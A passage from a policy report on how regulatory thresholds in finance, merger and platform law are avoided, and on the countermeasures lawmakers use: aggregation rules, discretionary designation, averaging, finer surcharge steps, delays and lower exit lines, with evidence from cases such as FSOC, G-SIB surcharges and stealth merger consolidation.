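| Stripchat | A year below 45 million users | Removed by the Commission | 17 months | Applied until four months after removal |
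| Facebook Marketplace | Fewer than 10,000 business users | Removed by the Commission | 20 months | Applied from March 2024 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Importance of the service | Never designated | Not applicable; investigation took 5 months | None |

The Commission made both removals because the measured user count had fallen, not because of a court judgment. Zalando and Amazon were still on its list in November 2026, more than three years after they sued.

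The timing of an argument mattered at least as much as its quality. Apple and Microsoft made their case for the four services before designation and had no duties for them while the Commission investigated. Zalando made its case after designation and had to comply for two years before it got a ruling. A company that expects to cross a threshold therefore has good reason to argue early, and under the DSA it can only do so about its own user count.

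## Rules against splitting firms, and powers to designate below the line

Almost anything large falls below a numerical threshold if its owner may count it in pieces, as Apple tried to do by claiming that it ran five App Stores. Lawmakers respond in two main ways. Aggregation rules require the pieces to be counted together. Discretionary powers let officials put a company in the stricter tier even if its figures are too low or the law sets no figure.

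### Which companies count as one

An aggregation rule needs a definition of common control, and most definitions use one or more of three tests. The first compares an owner's share of a company with a fixed percentage. The second is based on voting power, such as the right to appoint most of the directors, which an owner may hold by contract or through special shares. The third is based on actual influence, so regulators have to find out who directs the company in practice.

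US banking law uses all three. A company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. According to PolicyRisk, the law presumes that a company with less than 5% of the votes does not control the bank.

How a rule defines an affiliate can decide whether a group crosses a threshold. A bank is exempt from the cap on debit card fees only if it and its affiliates together have less than $10 billion in assets. Suppose an investment company owns all of bank A ($6 billion in assets), 30% of bank B ($5 billion) and 20% of bank C ($4 billion), and a contract lets it set bank C's lending policy.

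| Test of control | Banks counted together | Combined assets | Banks that lose the higher fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of the votes | A | $6 billion | None |
| At least 25% of the votes | A and B | $11 billion | A and B |
| At least 25% of the votes, or a controlling influence | A, B and C | $15 billion | A, B and C |

The last row is closest to the actual American rule. Bank B's assets count in full, although other people own 70% of it. If the investment company had raised its stake in bank B from 24.9% to 25%, both A and B could have lost their exemption. The control test is therefore a threshold too, and investors in banks often stop at 24.9% or 4.9%.

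Laws also differ in how they treat firms identified as affiliates. The CFPB supervises any bank above $10 billion and all of that bank's affiliates, but it measures each bank separately. In the example, all three banks would lose the higher debit fees, but none would come under CFPB supervision. This gives an owner of several mid-sized banks a reason not to merge them.

### Splitting a purchase, a deposit or a service

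Under American merger law, a company's size includes the rest of its corporate group. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a merger or purchase above a threshold, about $134 million in 2026. For deals up to about four times that value, the duty also depends on the size of the buyer and the seller. Each side's size includes its "ultimate parent" (the person or company that nobody else controls) and everything that parent controls, so a small subsidiary of a large group counts as large.

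Buying in stages rarely avoids the reporting requirement, because shares the buyer already holds count toward the total. A buyer that has acquired $80 million of a company's shares must report a second $80 million purchase, because it would bring the buyer's holding to $160 million.

The ultimate-parent test has a gap, though. For a corporation, controlling it means holding at least half of the votes or a contractual right to name at least half of the directors. Suppose three investors each put up a third of the money for a new company, which then buys a manufacturer. None of them controls the new company, so it is its own ultimate parent. Since it has no business yet, it may be too small to have to report the deal.

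That result is reasonable if the three investors are real partners. If one of them is the true buyer and the others are there to keep its share below half, a general anti-avoidance clause applies. It requires officials to disregard any transaction or device whose purpose is to avoid notification, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. That purpose is hard to prove. Nearly all the companies that restructured to escape financial regulation could also give a commercial reason, and some of those reasons were true.

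American law on cash reports adds a criminal offence to an aggregation rule. A bank must add up the cash transactions it knows one person made in a day, and report them if the total is over $10,000. Someone who deposits $9,000 three times in a day therefore triggers a report for $27,000. Making the same deposits on three different days keeps each daily total below the threshold, but it is a crime if the purpose is to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned and the tax on it paid.

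In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court made the offence much harder to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The court held that prosecutors had to show both that he meant to avoid the reports and that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed the second requirement within the year.

The easier standard led to many seizures of money from legal sources, which made up about nine in ten of the seizures that the Treasury's inspector general for tax sampled for a 2017 report. Small businesses that take a lot of cash have ordinary reasons to make deposits below $10,000, such as an insurance policy that covers only that much cash on the premises. In 2019 Congress barred the tax authority from seizing money for splitting unless the money came from a crime or the owner had split it to hide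 one.

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies the same idea to platforms. Article 13 forbids a company to avoid the law's thresholds by splitting its services through contractual, technical or other means, so this ban also depends on purpose. The Commission could reject Apple's division of the App Store without proving that Apple meant to avoid the thresholds, because it defined a service by what people use it for. Such a definition is easier to enforce than a ban on avoidance, and it applies regardless of when or why a company split its service.

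### What common control misses

Minority stakes are the simplest way to avoid an aggregation rule. Four investors with 24.9% each can own nearly all of a bank without any of them reaching 25%. The Federal Reserve can still find that one of them has a controlling influence, but it has to investigate to do so, which loses the certainty that made the numerical threshold attractive.

A firm can benefit from an exemption for small companies by contracting with them instead of owning them. When Chime, an American financial technology company, sold shares to the public in 2025, two banks with less than $10 billion in assets each issued its debit cards. Chime ran the app and brought in the customers, but it owned neither bank, so the debit-fee rule did not add their assets together. If one bank outgrew the exemption, Chime could in principle move its cards to another exempt bank.

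Investment funds create a similar gap in merger law. One manager may run ten funds and decide what each buys. If no investor has a right to half of a fund's profits, that fund is its own ultimate parent and counts separately from the other nine under the merger rules. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission proposed counting such funds together, but it left the change out of its 2024 overhaul of the filing rules.

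Aggregation also fails when independent firms take the same risk. Ten lenders with separate owners may all fund long-term loans with money that investors can withdraw overnight. None of them is large, and no definition of control would treat them as one company, but a panic could hit them all on the same day. To address this, regulators need rules that cover the activity at firms of any size.

### FSOC's power over nonbanks

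The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate a nonbank financial company of any size, so a company can't rule out designation by staying below a particular size. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the council to find that the company's distress, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat" to US financial stability. The council must consider ten listed factors, such as borrowing and links to other large firms, and any other risk-related factors it considers appropriate.

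The power is also hard to use. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the council's voting members, so four members can block it when all ten voting seats are filled. The Treasury Secretary can block it alone. The company can ask for a hearing and then sue, as MetLife did successfully, in either its home district or Washington.

FSOC can ordinarily designate only companies that are mainly financial, under the 85% test that MetLife said it failed. If an industrial or retail company arranges its business to evade the law, an anti-evasion clause lets FSOC place the company's financial activities under supervision. The Federal Reserve can then make the company move those activities into a separate holding company, so a manufacturer could not escape supervision just by keeping a huge lending business on its own books.

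But to use the anti-evasion clause, the council must show that the company is organised or operates so as to evade the law, and that its financial activities *would* threaten stability. The ordinary power requires only that they *could*. Both powers require a two-thirds vote. The council has announced four designations, all under the ordinary power.

The council's policy on designation has changed with each administration. Under guidance from 2012, staff screened companies with six numerical measures, including a minimum of $50 billion in assets, and then studied those the screen identified. The 2019 guidance made designation a last resort, for use only if regulators could not address the risky activity across the whole industry. The council removed that order of preference in 2023 and proposed restoring it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

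| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the activity before designating a company | Yes | No fixed order | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits | Required | Not required | Required |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into trouble | Required | Not required | Required |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Severe damage to the US economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the US economy |

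The 2026 proposal also adds a step after the first review, in which the council would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the danger. GE Capital had to work this out in more than a year of meetings after its designation. Under the proposal, a company could learn before it entered the tier what would keep it out, which would give it a target much as a threshold does.

FSOC was still working to finalise the proposal in July (FSOC, 2026). At its September 29 meeting, it voted on its budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026) but still did not adopt the new guidance.

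These changes have had no visible effect on the number of designated companies, which has been zero since October 2018. There is no public record of the council starting the designation process for any company since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The charter of the council's designation committee required it to meet every quarter. The committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, the period that inspectors general audited, because the council had not selected a company for it to consider (CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026)).

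That period includes more than three years under Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who wanted the power to be usable and whose council removed the obstacles added in 2019. The period ended less than a year after the council issued its new guidance in 2023, so the inspectors' evidence is a weak test of what that guidance might have done with more time. But the council also made no designations in the remaining months of the Biden administration.

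One possible explanation is that no nonbank is dangerous enough to designate any more. Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in 2019, said that designation had encouraged companies to reduce their risks. That fits GE Capital, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the largest nonbanks have generally grown since 2018. It gives two other explanations. Council members may not believe that designation makes the financial system safer, or the power may have become politically unusable.

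The political explanation fits the history best. The council took over a year after finishing its rules to designate anyone. With only four companies in the tier, each could complain that it faced burdens its competitors did not. Three of the four were insurers, so the industry could describe designation as an attempt to extend federal regulation to a field that Congress had left to the states. The Federal Reserve never finished the stricter rules for those insurers, so it could not show what designation would achieve.

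Opponents also object to the discretion itself. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who has a vote on the council, said in December 2025 that the idea was "misguided from the start" and that an activist council could use it to punish companies that did not support its agenda (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025)). No one has shown that the council has punished a company in this way. But it designated Prudential and later released it, even though the company had grown. Much of the reasoning was blacked out in the public version, so outsiders could not check whether the risk or the council had changed.

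Regulating activities instead would at least cover the ten independent lenders that an aggregation rule misses. But the council can only recommend such rules to other agencies, and it has used its formal procedure for doing so once, for money market funds in 2012. Regulators have adopted almost no activity-based rules since the council first gave them priority in 2019.

### Banks that could not leave

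Congress tried a different method for banks it had rescued. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis, which gave them access to government support. They could later have left the Federal Reserve's supervision by giving up their banks, but Section 117 of Dodd-Frank prevents this. It is known as the "Hotel California" rule, after the Eagles song about a hotel that guests can never leave. The rule applies to any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and that took part in the Treasury's main programme for buying bank shares. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the law treats it as though FSOC had designated it.

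The council normally needs a two-thirds vote to put a company in the tier, but under section 117 a rescued bank stays in unless two-thirds vote to release it. Four votes, enough to block a designation, are therefore also enough to keep a rescued bank under supervision. The law also identifies these banks by a past date and a past payment, neither of which a bank can change by restructuring.

Only one bank, Utah-based Zions Bancorporation, has left through the council. It had about $51 billion in assets on the date the rule used, barely enough to be covered. It had received $1.4 billion from the Treasury, which it repaid in 2012. Its chief executive, Harris Simmons, told Congress in 2015 that being above $50 billion had cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars and required nearly 500 extra full-time staff, according to ABA Banking Journal.

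Zions merged its holding company into its bank, which already held 99.7% of the group's assets. It appealed to FSOC in April 2018, and FSOC granted the appeal that September. *Final Decision of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) examined whether trouble at Zions could spread through losses to its creditors, a rapid sale of its assets, or the loss of services that customers could not replace. It found no significant risk from any of these. The FDIC could also use its ordinary procedure to close a bank with no holding company.

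Zions exited by changing its legal form, as Barclays and Deutsche Bank did, and the merger changed almost nothing about its business. In Zions's case, however, officials first examined the business and decided that the bank did not belong in the tier. Congress had largely agreed in May 2018, when it freed most banks between $50 billion and $100 billion from the stricter rules. Zions, with about $66 billion, therefore gained less from its appeal than it could have expected when it planned the merger.

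Section 117 did not cover large banks that had never had a holding company. *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (Labonte 2023) explains that the stricter rules cover bank holding companies, so they did not apply to Signature Bank or First Republic. Both banks had grown past $100 billion. When Signature failed in March 2023, at the same time as Silicon Valley Bank, regulators used emergency powers to stop the run from spreading. First Republic failed soon afterwards. Regulators then began writing proposals to cover all banks above $100 billion, with or without a holding company. A size threshold that ignored legal form would have covered both banks years earlier, without anyone having to foresee that they would fail.

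### iPadOS

The European Commission has used a discretionary power more successfully under the Digital Markets Act. The act lets it designate a service that fails one of the numerical tests if an investigation shows that the service is an important and lasting gateway between businesses and consumers.

iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, had fewer than the required 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had accepted that it was a separate service from iOS, the iPhone's operating system, which was far above the threshold. It opened an investigation into iPadOS on September 5, 2023, the day it named the first gatekeepers, and designated it on April 29, 2024.

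The Commission found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users. Its consumer numbers were close to the threshold, and the Commission expected them to rise. It also found that consumers were unlikely to switch to other tablets because they owned other Apple products, and that businesses such as game developers needed to reach iPad owners. Apple then had six months to comply.

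The designation took less than eight months, which was slower than an automatic threshold but faster than FSOC's first designations. A single authority made the decision, without needing a two-thirds vote of agency heads. Apple was already a gatekeeper with staff and procedures for complying with the act, and its new duties resembled those it already had for the iPhone. Because iPadOS missed only one threshold, and narrowly, the Commission could also argue that it was nearly the same as a service the law covered automatically, whereas FSOC had no such benchmark for an insurer.

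This suggests that discretion works best just below a threshold, where officials have to explain a small departure from a number that lawmakers chose. The EU's AI Act similarly combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it. A company that knows officials can designate it at 44 million users also gains less from stopping there. How much less depends on whether it expects them to act. After twelve years without a new designation, a large American insurer has good reason to expect that officials won't.

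## Averaging, grace periods, phase-ins and finer scales

Lawmakers can also change how a threshold applies without moving it. They can measure a firm over a year instead of on one day, delay its new duties, make the regulated tier harder to leave than to enter, or replace one large increase in duties with several smaller ones. Each of these changes discourages some kind of avoidance, but some also create new ways around the rule.

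### One day, four quarters or a whole year

A bank with $10 billion or more in assets on December 31 must comply with the cap on debit card fees by the following July 1. If a merger takes a bank past $10 billion on December 30, 2026, the bank loses the higher fees in July 2027. If the merger closes on January 2, 2027 instead, the bank keeps them until July 2028. Waiting three days could have earned First Midwest another $7 million to $9 million in fees.

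Bank supervisors usually measure assets on several dates. The Federal Reserve assigns large banks to size categories by their average assets over the last four quarter-ends. The CFPB begins to supervise a bank after its assets have been above $10 billion at four quarter-ends in a row, and stops only after they have been at or below $10 billion at four in a row. EagleBank could therefore remain on the CFPB's list with $9.90 billion in assets.

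Suppose a bank that the CFPB does not yet supervise reports $10.2 billion in March, June and September, and $9.9 billion in December. Applied to a $10 billion threshold, the three tests give different answers:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Assets on December 31 | Below the threshold |
| Average of four quarter-ends | Above it, at $10.125 billion |
| Four quarter-ends in a row above it | Not met, and the count starts again |

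The bank can avoid the test of four quarter-ends in a row by falling below the threshold at one quarter-end a year. To bring its average below the threshold, it would have to shrink below $9.4 billion in December. But a bank that shrinks briefly at every quarter-end lowers this average by the full amount of the cut, because the average uses only quarter-end figures.

A daily average closes that gap. Suppose a G-SIB with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets has a score of 335, just above the threshold of 330, and cuts its score by 10 points for the last five business days of the year. If regulators look only at December 31, the score is 325 and the surcharge falls by 0.5 percentage points, which lowers the bank's required capital by $2.5 billion. If they average the score over 250 business days, the same cut lowers it by only 0.2 points, to 334.8, and the surcharge doesn't change. To get below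 330, the bank would have to keep up the 10-point cut for more than half the year.

A bank very close to a threshold could still gain from a late cut. If its score has averaged 331 over the first 225 days, a 16-point cut over the last 25 days lowers the full-year average to 329.4, which rounds to 329. Few banks will be that close, and the cut must last five weeks instead of five days, so the bank loses more business.

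Averaging also leaves the notch in place, so a bank that can no longer cut its score for a week still has the same reason to cut it permanently. The Risk.net article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* raises the possibility that averaging for the G-SIB surcharge would calm lending markets at year-end but reduce how much business banks are willing to take on. Under averaging, banks would hold the capital that regulators meant them to hold, so whether this reduction is good or bad depends on whether the surcharge is set at the right level.

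### The new averages for G-SIBs

In its first draft of measures against window dressing, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks calculate their G-SIB indicators from average values over the reporting year instead of year-end values, starting in January 2027. The Committee asked whether the averages should use daily, month-end or quarter-end figures and preferred daily ones, according to an analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The Basel Committee (2026) published the final measures on October 16, 2026, together with a consultation on the rest of the G-SIB method.

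According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024), the draft would also have used average exposures to choose the sample of about 75 banks whose totals determine each bank's score. To limit the reporting burden, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) raised the option of applying the change to fewer banks. The final measures may differ from the draft in frequency, scope and starting date.

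GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, opposed the reasoning behind the draft. Their *GFMA IIF ISDA Response BCBS G SIB window dressing consultation* argued that the committee had no robust evidence of window dressing, and asked national regulators to wait for the committee to finish before choosing their own averages.

The US central bank did not wait. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve withdrew a reform it had proposed in 2023 and published a new one, which would replace nine of the indicators' year-end values with averages:

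| Figure used | Indicators | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average of daily values | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; notional amount of derivatives; securities held for trading or sale | Banks can change these quickly, and already track much of the data every day |
| Average of monthly values | Securities issued; assets held for clients; hard-to-value assets; foreign claims; foreign liabilities | Some are hard to change by a given date, and others are costly to calculate |
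| No change | Payments; underwriting; short-term funding | The figures already cover a whole period |

This largely follows the theory of bunching, since the most frequent measurement applies to what banks can most easily adjust. Derivatives, the one indicator that American G-SIBs clearly cut at year-end, would be measured as an average of daily values. The approach is weaker for foreign claims, because a bank could still reduce them at each of the twelve month-ends. The Federal Reserve chose monthly values for them partly because some banks have to work out by hand where each guarantor is located, which is a reason to measure them less often but doesn't prevent such reductions.

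Only G-SIBs would have to report daily and monthly averages. Other large banks would average their four quarter-end figures, because the Federal Reserve thinks they have less reason to manage their scores and less capacity to collect the data. That is reasonable for a bank with 40 points, but a bank with 128 has much to gain from staying below 130. It could make cuts only at quarter-end and lower its average as much as if it had kept them up all year.

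As of early December 2026, the Federal Reserve had not adopted the proposal. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had said the Fed was preparing to finish the surcharge rule along with broader capital rules. A day later, Walker's (2026) *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* still described the reforms as a possibility.

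### Steps of 0.1 points instead of 0.5

The same proposal would divide each step of the American surcharge into five, so that the surcharge rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of score instead of 0.5 percentage points for every 100. The change would apply to the second score that American G-SIBs calculate. The Basel-style score would keep its wide steps to match other countries' rules.

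| Second score | Surcharge now | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 235 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 325 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 335 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A bank in the middle of a current range would face the same surcharge as before. (The proposal's text gives 2.5% for a score of 280, but its own formula gives 1.5%.) Surcharges would rise for banks near the top of a range, where the Federal Reserve reports that scores tend to cluster, especially at year-end. The banks that have managed their scores most closely would therefore lose most from this part of the reform.

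For the bank in the earlier example, falling from 335 to 325 would lower its surcharge by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, saving $500 million of capital instead of $2.5 billion. But smaller steps also let more banks gain from shrinking. A bank with 380 points now needs to cut 51 points to reach a lower surcharge, and would need to cut only 11 under the proposal. Theory predicts that when lawmakers split a large step into smaller ones, more firms hold back but each has less reason to. If the Federal Reserve adopted the smaller steps and kept the year-end figures, nearly every G-SIB could save a little capital by shrinking in December, so the smaller steps work much better when combined with averaging.

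Finer steps would change a bank's surcharge more often, but by less each time. Banks object that their capital requirements would become more volatile, and in 2015 the Federal Reserve chose wide steps so that modest changes in a bank's business would generally not change its surcharge. The objection has some merit, but it confuses how often the surcharge changes with how much. Suppose a bank's score moves by 10 points each year, up or down, from a starting point that could be anywhere in a range. With steps of 100 points, it has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold, which changes the surcharge by 0.5 percentage points. With steps of 20, the chance is 50%, but the change is only 0.1 percentage points. The average yearly change is 0.05 percentage points in both cases, but the standard deviation, which gives more weight to large changes, falls from about 0.16 to 0.07.

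Frequent small changes may still be a nuisance for a bank that sets its dividends years ahead. But banks usually hold more capital than the minimum, and a reserve large enough for an occasional jump of 0.5 points is more than enough for changes of 0.1 points.

The Federal Reserve has used averaging to reduce volatility elsewhere. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) completed changes to its stress tests, which help determine how much capital each large bank must hold. The board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. If a bank's estimated loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, its requirement will at first reflect a loss of 4%. Averaging reduces the effect of a quirk in one year's scenario, but it also means that a bank that has become riskier holds too little capital for a year.

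### Multipliers that keep up with the economy

The second American score has also drifted upward, because its multipliers have not changed since 2015 while inflation and ordinary growth have raised the dollar amounts. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight G-SIBs' second scores rose by 18% in total, while their Basel-style scores, which measure shares of a global total, fell by 3%.

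The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of the multipliers by 1.2, so a bank that gets 360 points from the affected categories would get 300. It would then lower those multipliers each year in line with the average growth of the US economy over three years, so a bank that grows only as fast as the economy would keep its score. A separate change would reduce the weight of short-term funding from about 30% of the total to 20%, which the Federal Reserve says it had intended from the start.

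The one-time cut is easier to dispute than the yearly adjustment. It treats the whole gap between the two scores since 2019 as a fault in the second one, but the first score measures relative size, so it would also stay flat if all the world's largest banks had become more dangerous together. Six American banks now face a higher surcharge at home than they would under the Basel method, and Walker reports that the gap is the widest on record. The Federal Reserve intended part of that gap, because it designed the second score to be stricter.

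### Delays and gradual starts

In France, since 2020, most duties that begin at a staff threshold apply only after a firm has been at or above it for five calendar years in a row. Under a separate rule, a works council gets its wider powers once the firm has had at least 50 employees for twelve months in a row.

The delay helps a firm that crosses a threshold by accident or shrinks again soon afterwards, because it may never have to comply. The delay is less useful to a firm that expects to stay large. If its owners discount future costs at 5% a year, postponing a permanent cost by five years reduces its present value by 22%. In the basic theory of notches, the range of firms that hold back is proportional to the square root of the cost, so it would narrow by 11%. Owners who are short of cash or think less far ahead would respond more to the delay.

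Under the French rule, one year below the threshold restarts the count, so a firm with 52 employees for four years and 49 in the fifth can return to 52 and be exempt for another five years. If dropping below the threshold for a year costs little, some firms could postpone the duties indefinitely.

A phase-in raises the cost gradually instead. Before the 2019 law, a French firm that grew past the staff threshold for the local transport levy paid nothing for three years, then 25%, 50% and 75% of the levy over the next three. This saved it four and a half years' payments in total, nearly as much as a five-year delay would, but without a sudden jump at the end. Some duties, such as setting up a works council, are hard to phase in because they can't easily be divided.

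An increase in the G-SIB surcharge is also delayed, taking effect a year later than a reduction would. This gives a bank time to raise capital, but also a second chance to lower its score. If it succeeds in the next year's figures, the higher surcharge may never apply. Lowering the score is easier when regulators use a year-end figure, because the bank needs to look small on only one more day, whereas with averages it would have to change its business for most of a year.

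### Leaving at a lower line than entering

If firms enter and leave a tier at the same threshold, a firm close to it may move in and out every year. Regulators can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for leaving, a design that engineers call hysteresis.

The Securities and Exchange Commission sets lower thresholds for leaving a filer category than for entering it, based on public float, the value of a company's shares held by outsiders. Under rules it adopted in 2020, a company with a float of $75 million could become an "accelerated filer", with earlier deadlines for its reports, and could leave that status because of its size only if its float fell below $60 million. For the next tier, the entry threshold was $700 million and the exit threshold was $560 million. The previous exit thresholds were $50 million and $500 million.

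If the entry and exit thresholds were both $75 million, a company with a float of $78 million could escape by arranging a 4% drop on the measuring day. With the exit threshold at $60 million, it needs a 23% drop, which is hard to arrange without harming its shareholders. The Federal Reserve gets a similar effect by letting a bank leave a size category only after four consecutive quarter-ends below the threshold. The Digital Services Act requires a year below 45 million users.

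A lower exit line should reduce avoidance by firms above the threshold, but it may increase avoidance among those just below. If a company knows that it can't easily leave, it has more reason to avoid entering, even if the rise in its share price that would take it over the threshold might be temporary. Companies that have truly shrunk to $65 million also keep duties that a company growing toward the threshold doesn't have at the same size.

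### Silicon Valley Bank and the cost of waiting

Silicon Valley Bank grew much faster than the rules were designed for, and averaging delayed its move into a higher size category. Its parent company had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. At the end of 2020 it had about $116 billion, but the average of its last four quarter-ends was only about $93 billion, so it did not enter the category for banks above $100 billion until 2021.

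According to the Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review, the bank would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024, because new entrants had a transition period that ran past the 2022 test and supervisors tested banks of that size only every second year. The bank also moved to a new team of supervisors, who did not issue their first ratings under the large-bank system until August 2022, and it failed on March 10, 2023.

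The review also lists standards that did not apply because the 2019 reform had removed them for banks of this size and type. The most important was the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. The review estimates that the bank would have been about 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. This is an argument about where lawmakers should draw the tiers, because more time would not have made the bank subject to the full ratio unless it had grown or changed its funding.

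An earlier stress test probably would not have saved the bank. The bank had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. But the main scenario in the 2022 test assumed a recession with falling rates, which would have raised the value of those bonds, so the test could have made the bank look safer than it was. Preparing for the test might still have exposed the bank's poor risk management, but supervisors had already found many weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them in time.

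The liquidity standard is more likely to have made a difference, since a shortfall would have forced the bank to act months earlier. But depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day and tried to take out about $100 billion the next, far faster than the standard provides for. Michael Barr, who led the review, concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, denied that they contributed to it. Barr's more cautious claim fits the evidence better, though there is little evidence that the delay alone did harm.

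A delay is most dangerous when a firm grows quickly, because the firm can become important before the rule applies to it. Regulators could shorten the delay for such firms, or impose the duties immediately once a firm is, say, 50% above the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank would have passed that higher level in the first half of 2021.

### What researchers have been able to test

The evidence is strongest for averaging. At quarter-end, banks pulled back from overnight lending much less in countries where the leverage ratio used daily averages. Countries differ in other ways, but few of those differences would matter only in the last days of a quarter. Nobody has yet observed how G-SIBs behave when their surcharge depends on averages.

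The evidence for smaller steps is indirect. Bunching changed as predicted after reforms to Pakistan's income tax and the American bank tiers, but neither case shows what happens when regulators divide a capital surcharge into steps of 0.1 points. The Federal Reserve's proposal for smaller steps therefore relies mainly on theory.

A short delay did not prevent bunching in the one case with good data. The 1995 US rules on community lending counted a bank as large only after two year-ends above $250 million, yet banks still bunched below that threshold. France's delay is longer, at five years, but researchers have not separated its effect from that of the official headcounts introduced shortly before.

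The case for lower exit lines rests mostly on reasoning, but the SEC's 2020 change offers a way to test it. The change let companies with floats between $50 million and $60 million leave the accelerated tier. If difficulty leaving the tier discourages companies from entering it, those just below $75 million should have become more willing to cross that line after the change. But the SEC also exempted many low-revenue companies from the tier at the same time, so a researcher would have to look at companies with revenue of $100 million or more.

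## Whether avoidance lowered the risk or moved it

Lawmakers set thresholds to prevent some harm, such as a financial crisis or a release of poisonous gas. When a firm stays below a threshold, the harm may become less likely, or it may only move to other people. Four questions help to tell these outcomes apart:

1. Does the measured quantity itself cause the harm? A smaller tank of chlorine can release less gas, but a smaller bank isn't safer if it has kept its riskiest loans.
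2. Is the change lasting? A bank that shrinks for the last week of December is as large as ever for the other 51 weeks.
3. Does the activity reappear in another firm or place? If so, the risk depends on who has taken it over.
4. Does supervision lose sight of it? Regulators can respond to a risk that has moved only if they can still see it.

Here is how some firms' responses to thresholds in finance and labour law fare on this test:

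| Response | Does the quantity cause the harm? | Did the change last? | Did the activity reappear? | Did supervision lose sight of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital's sales | Partly; short-term debt mattered more than total assets | Yes | Most lending did, under new owners | Depends on the buyer |
| Year-end derivatives cuts | Only loosely | No | Yes, at the same banks in January | No; supervisors also receive data for other quarters |
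| Foreign banks' transfers to US branches | Partly | Yes | Yes, in the same country | No, but weaker capital rules applied |
| Under-reported staff in France | No | Nothing changed except the reported figure | It never left | Largely; employees relied on the false figure |

Only GE Capital's case looks like a real reduction in risk, mainly because most of its short-term borrowing ended. Even in that case, nobody can measure how much less likely a financial crisis became, because crises are too rare. Researchers have had more success measuring harms that occur every year, such as higher prices and worse medical care.

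### Mergers that companies no longer had to report

American law forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition, whatever their size. The notification threshold only determines which mergers must be reported to officials beforehand. Until Congress required notification in 1976, rivals often merged quietly and combined their businesses before anyone could object. The government's challenge to one such merger, between two natural gas companies, lasted 17 years.

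In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from about $15 million to $50 million, so companies between those values could avoid notification without shrinking or restructuring. What followed is therefore good evidence of what happens when regulators lose sight of an activity.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied what happened when a higher reporting threshold exempted many mergers from notification. Total notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. The paper compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers from 1994 to 2011. The two kinds had risen and fallen together before the exemption. Afterwards, in the newly exempt range, there were about 324 more same-industry mergers a year than the trend in other mergers would have predicted. No such gap opened among larger mergers, which companies still had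 to report.

The government had been blocking only about 13 mergers a year, so it cannot have stopped 324 directly. Wollmann's explanation is deterrence, meaning that rivals don't propose a merger if they expect officials to block it. Avoiding the cost of a notification would not explain the pattern, since mergers between companies in different industries avoided the same cost. But some harmless mergers between rivals may also have gone ahead because the companies no longer feared a mistaken challenge.

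Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, makes this point and adds that an industry category is much broader than a market. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart are in the same industry but don't compete. In 52 of 80 American cartel cases, the category was at least 100 times as large as the business the cartel apparently covered. Wollmann accepts that his 2019 study does not measure harm.

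The 2001 change also had a smaller total effect than some accounts imply. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) mentions more than $400 billion of output, but that figure covers all exempt same-industry mergers over the whole period, including many that were already exempt before 2001. The mergers that the change caused involved companies with combined revenue of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to calculations in Wollmann's (2018) *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*.

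Companies also became more secretive. Officials may challenge an exempt merger if they learn of it, so publicity is risky for the buyer. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that about 60% of mergers had no published price, and that after 2001 the number of such mergers grew by almost 50% relative to those with a published price. A growing share of the mergers without a published price were between companies in the same industry.

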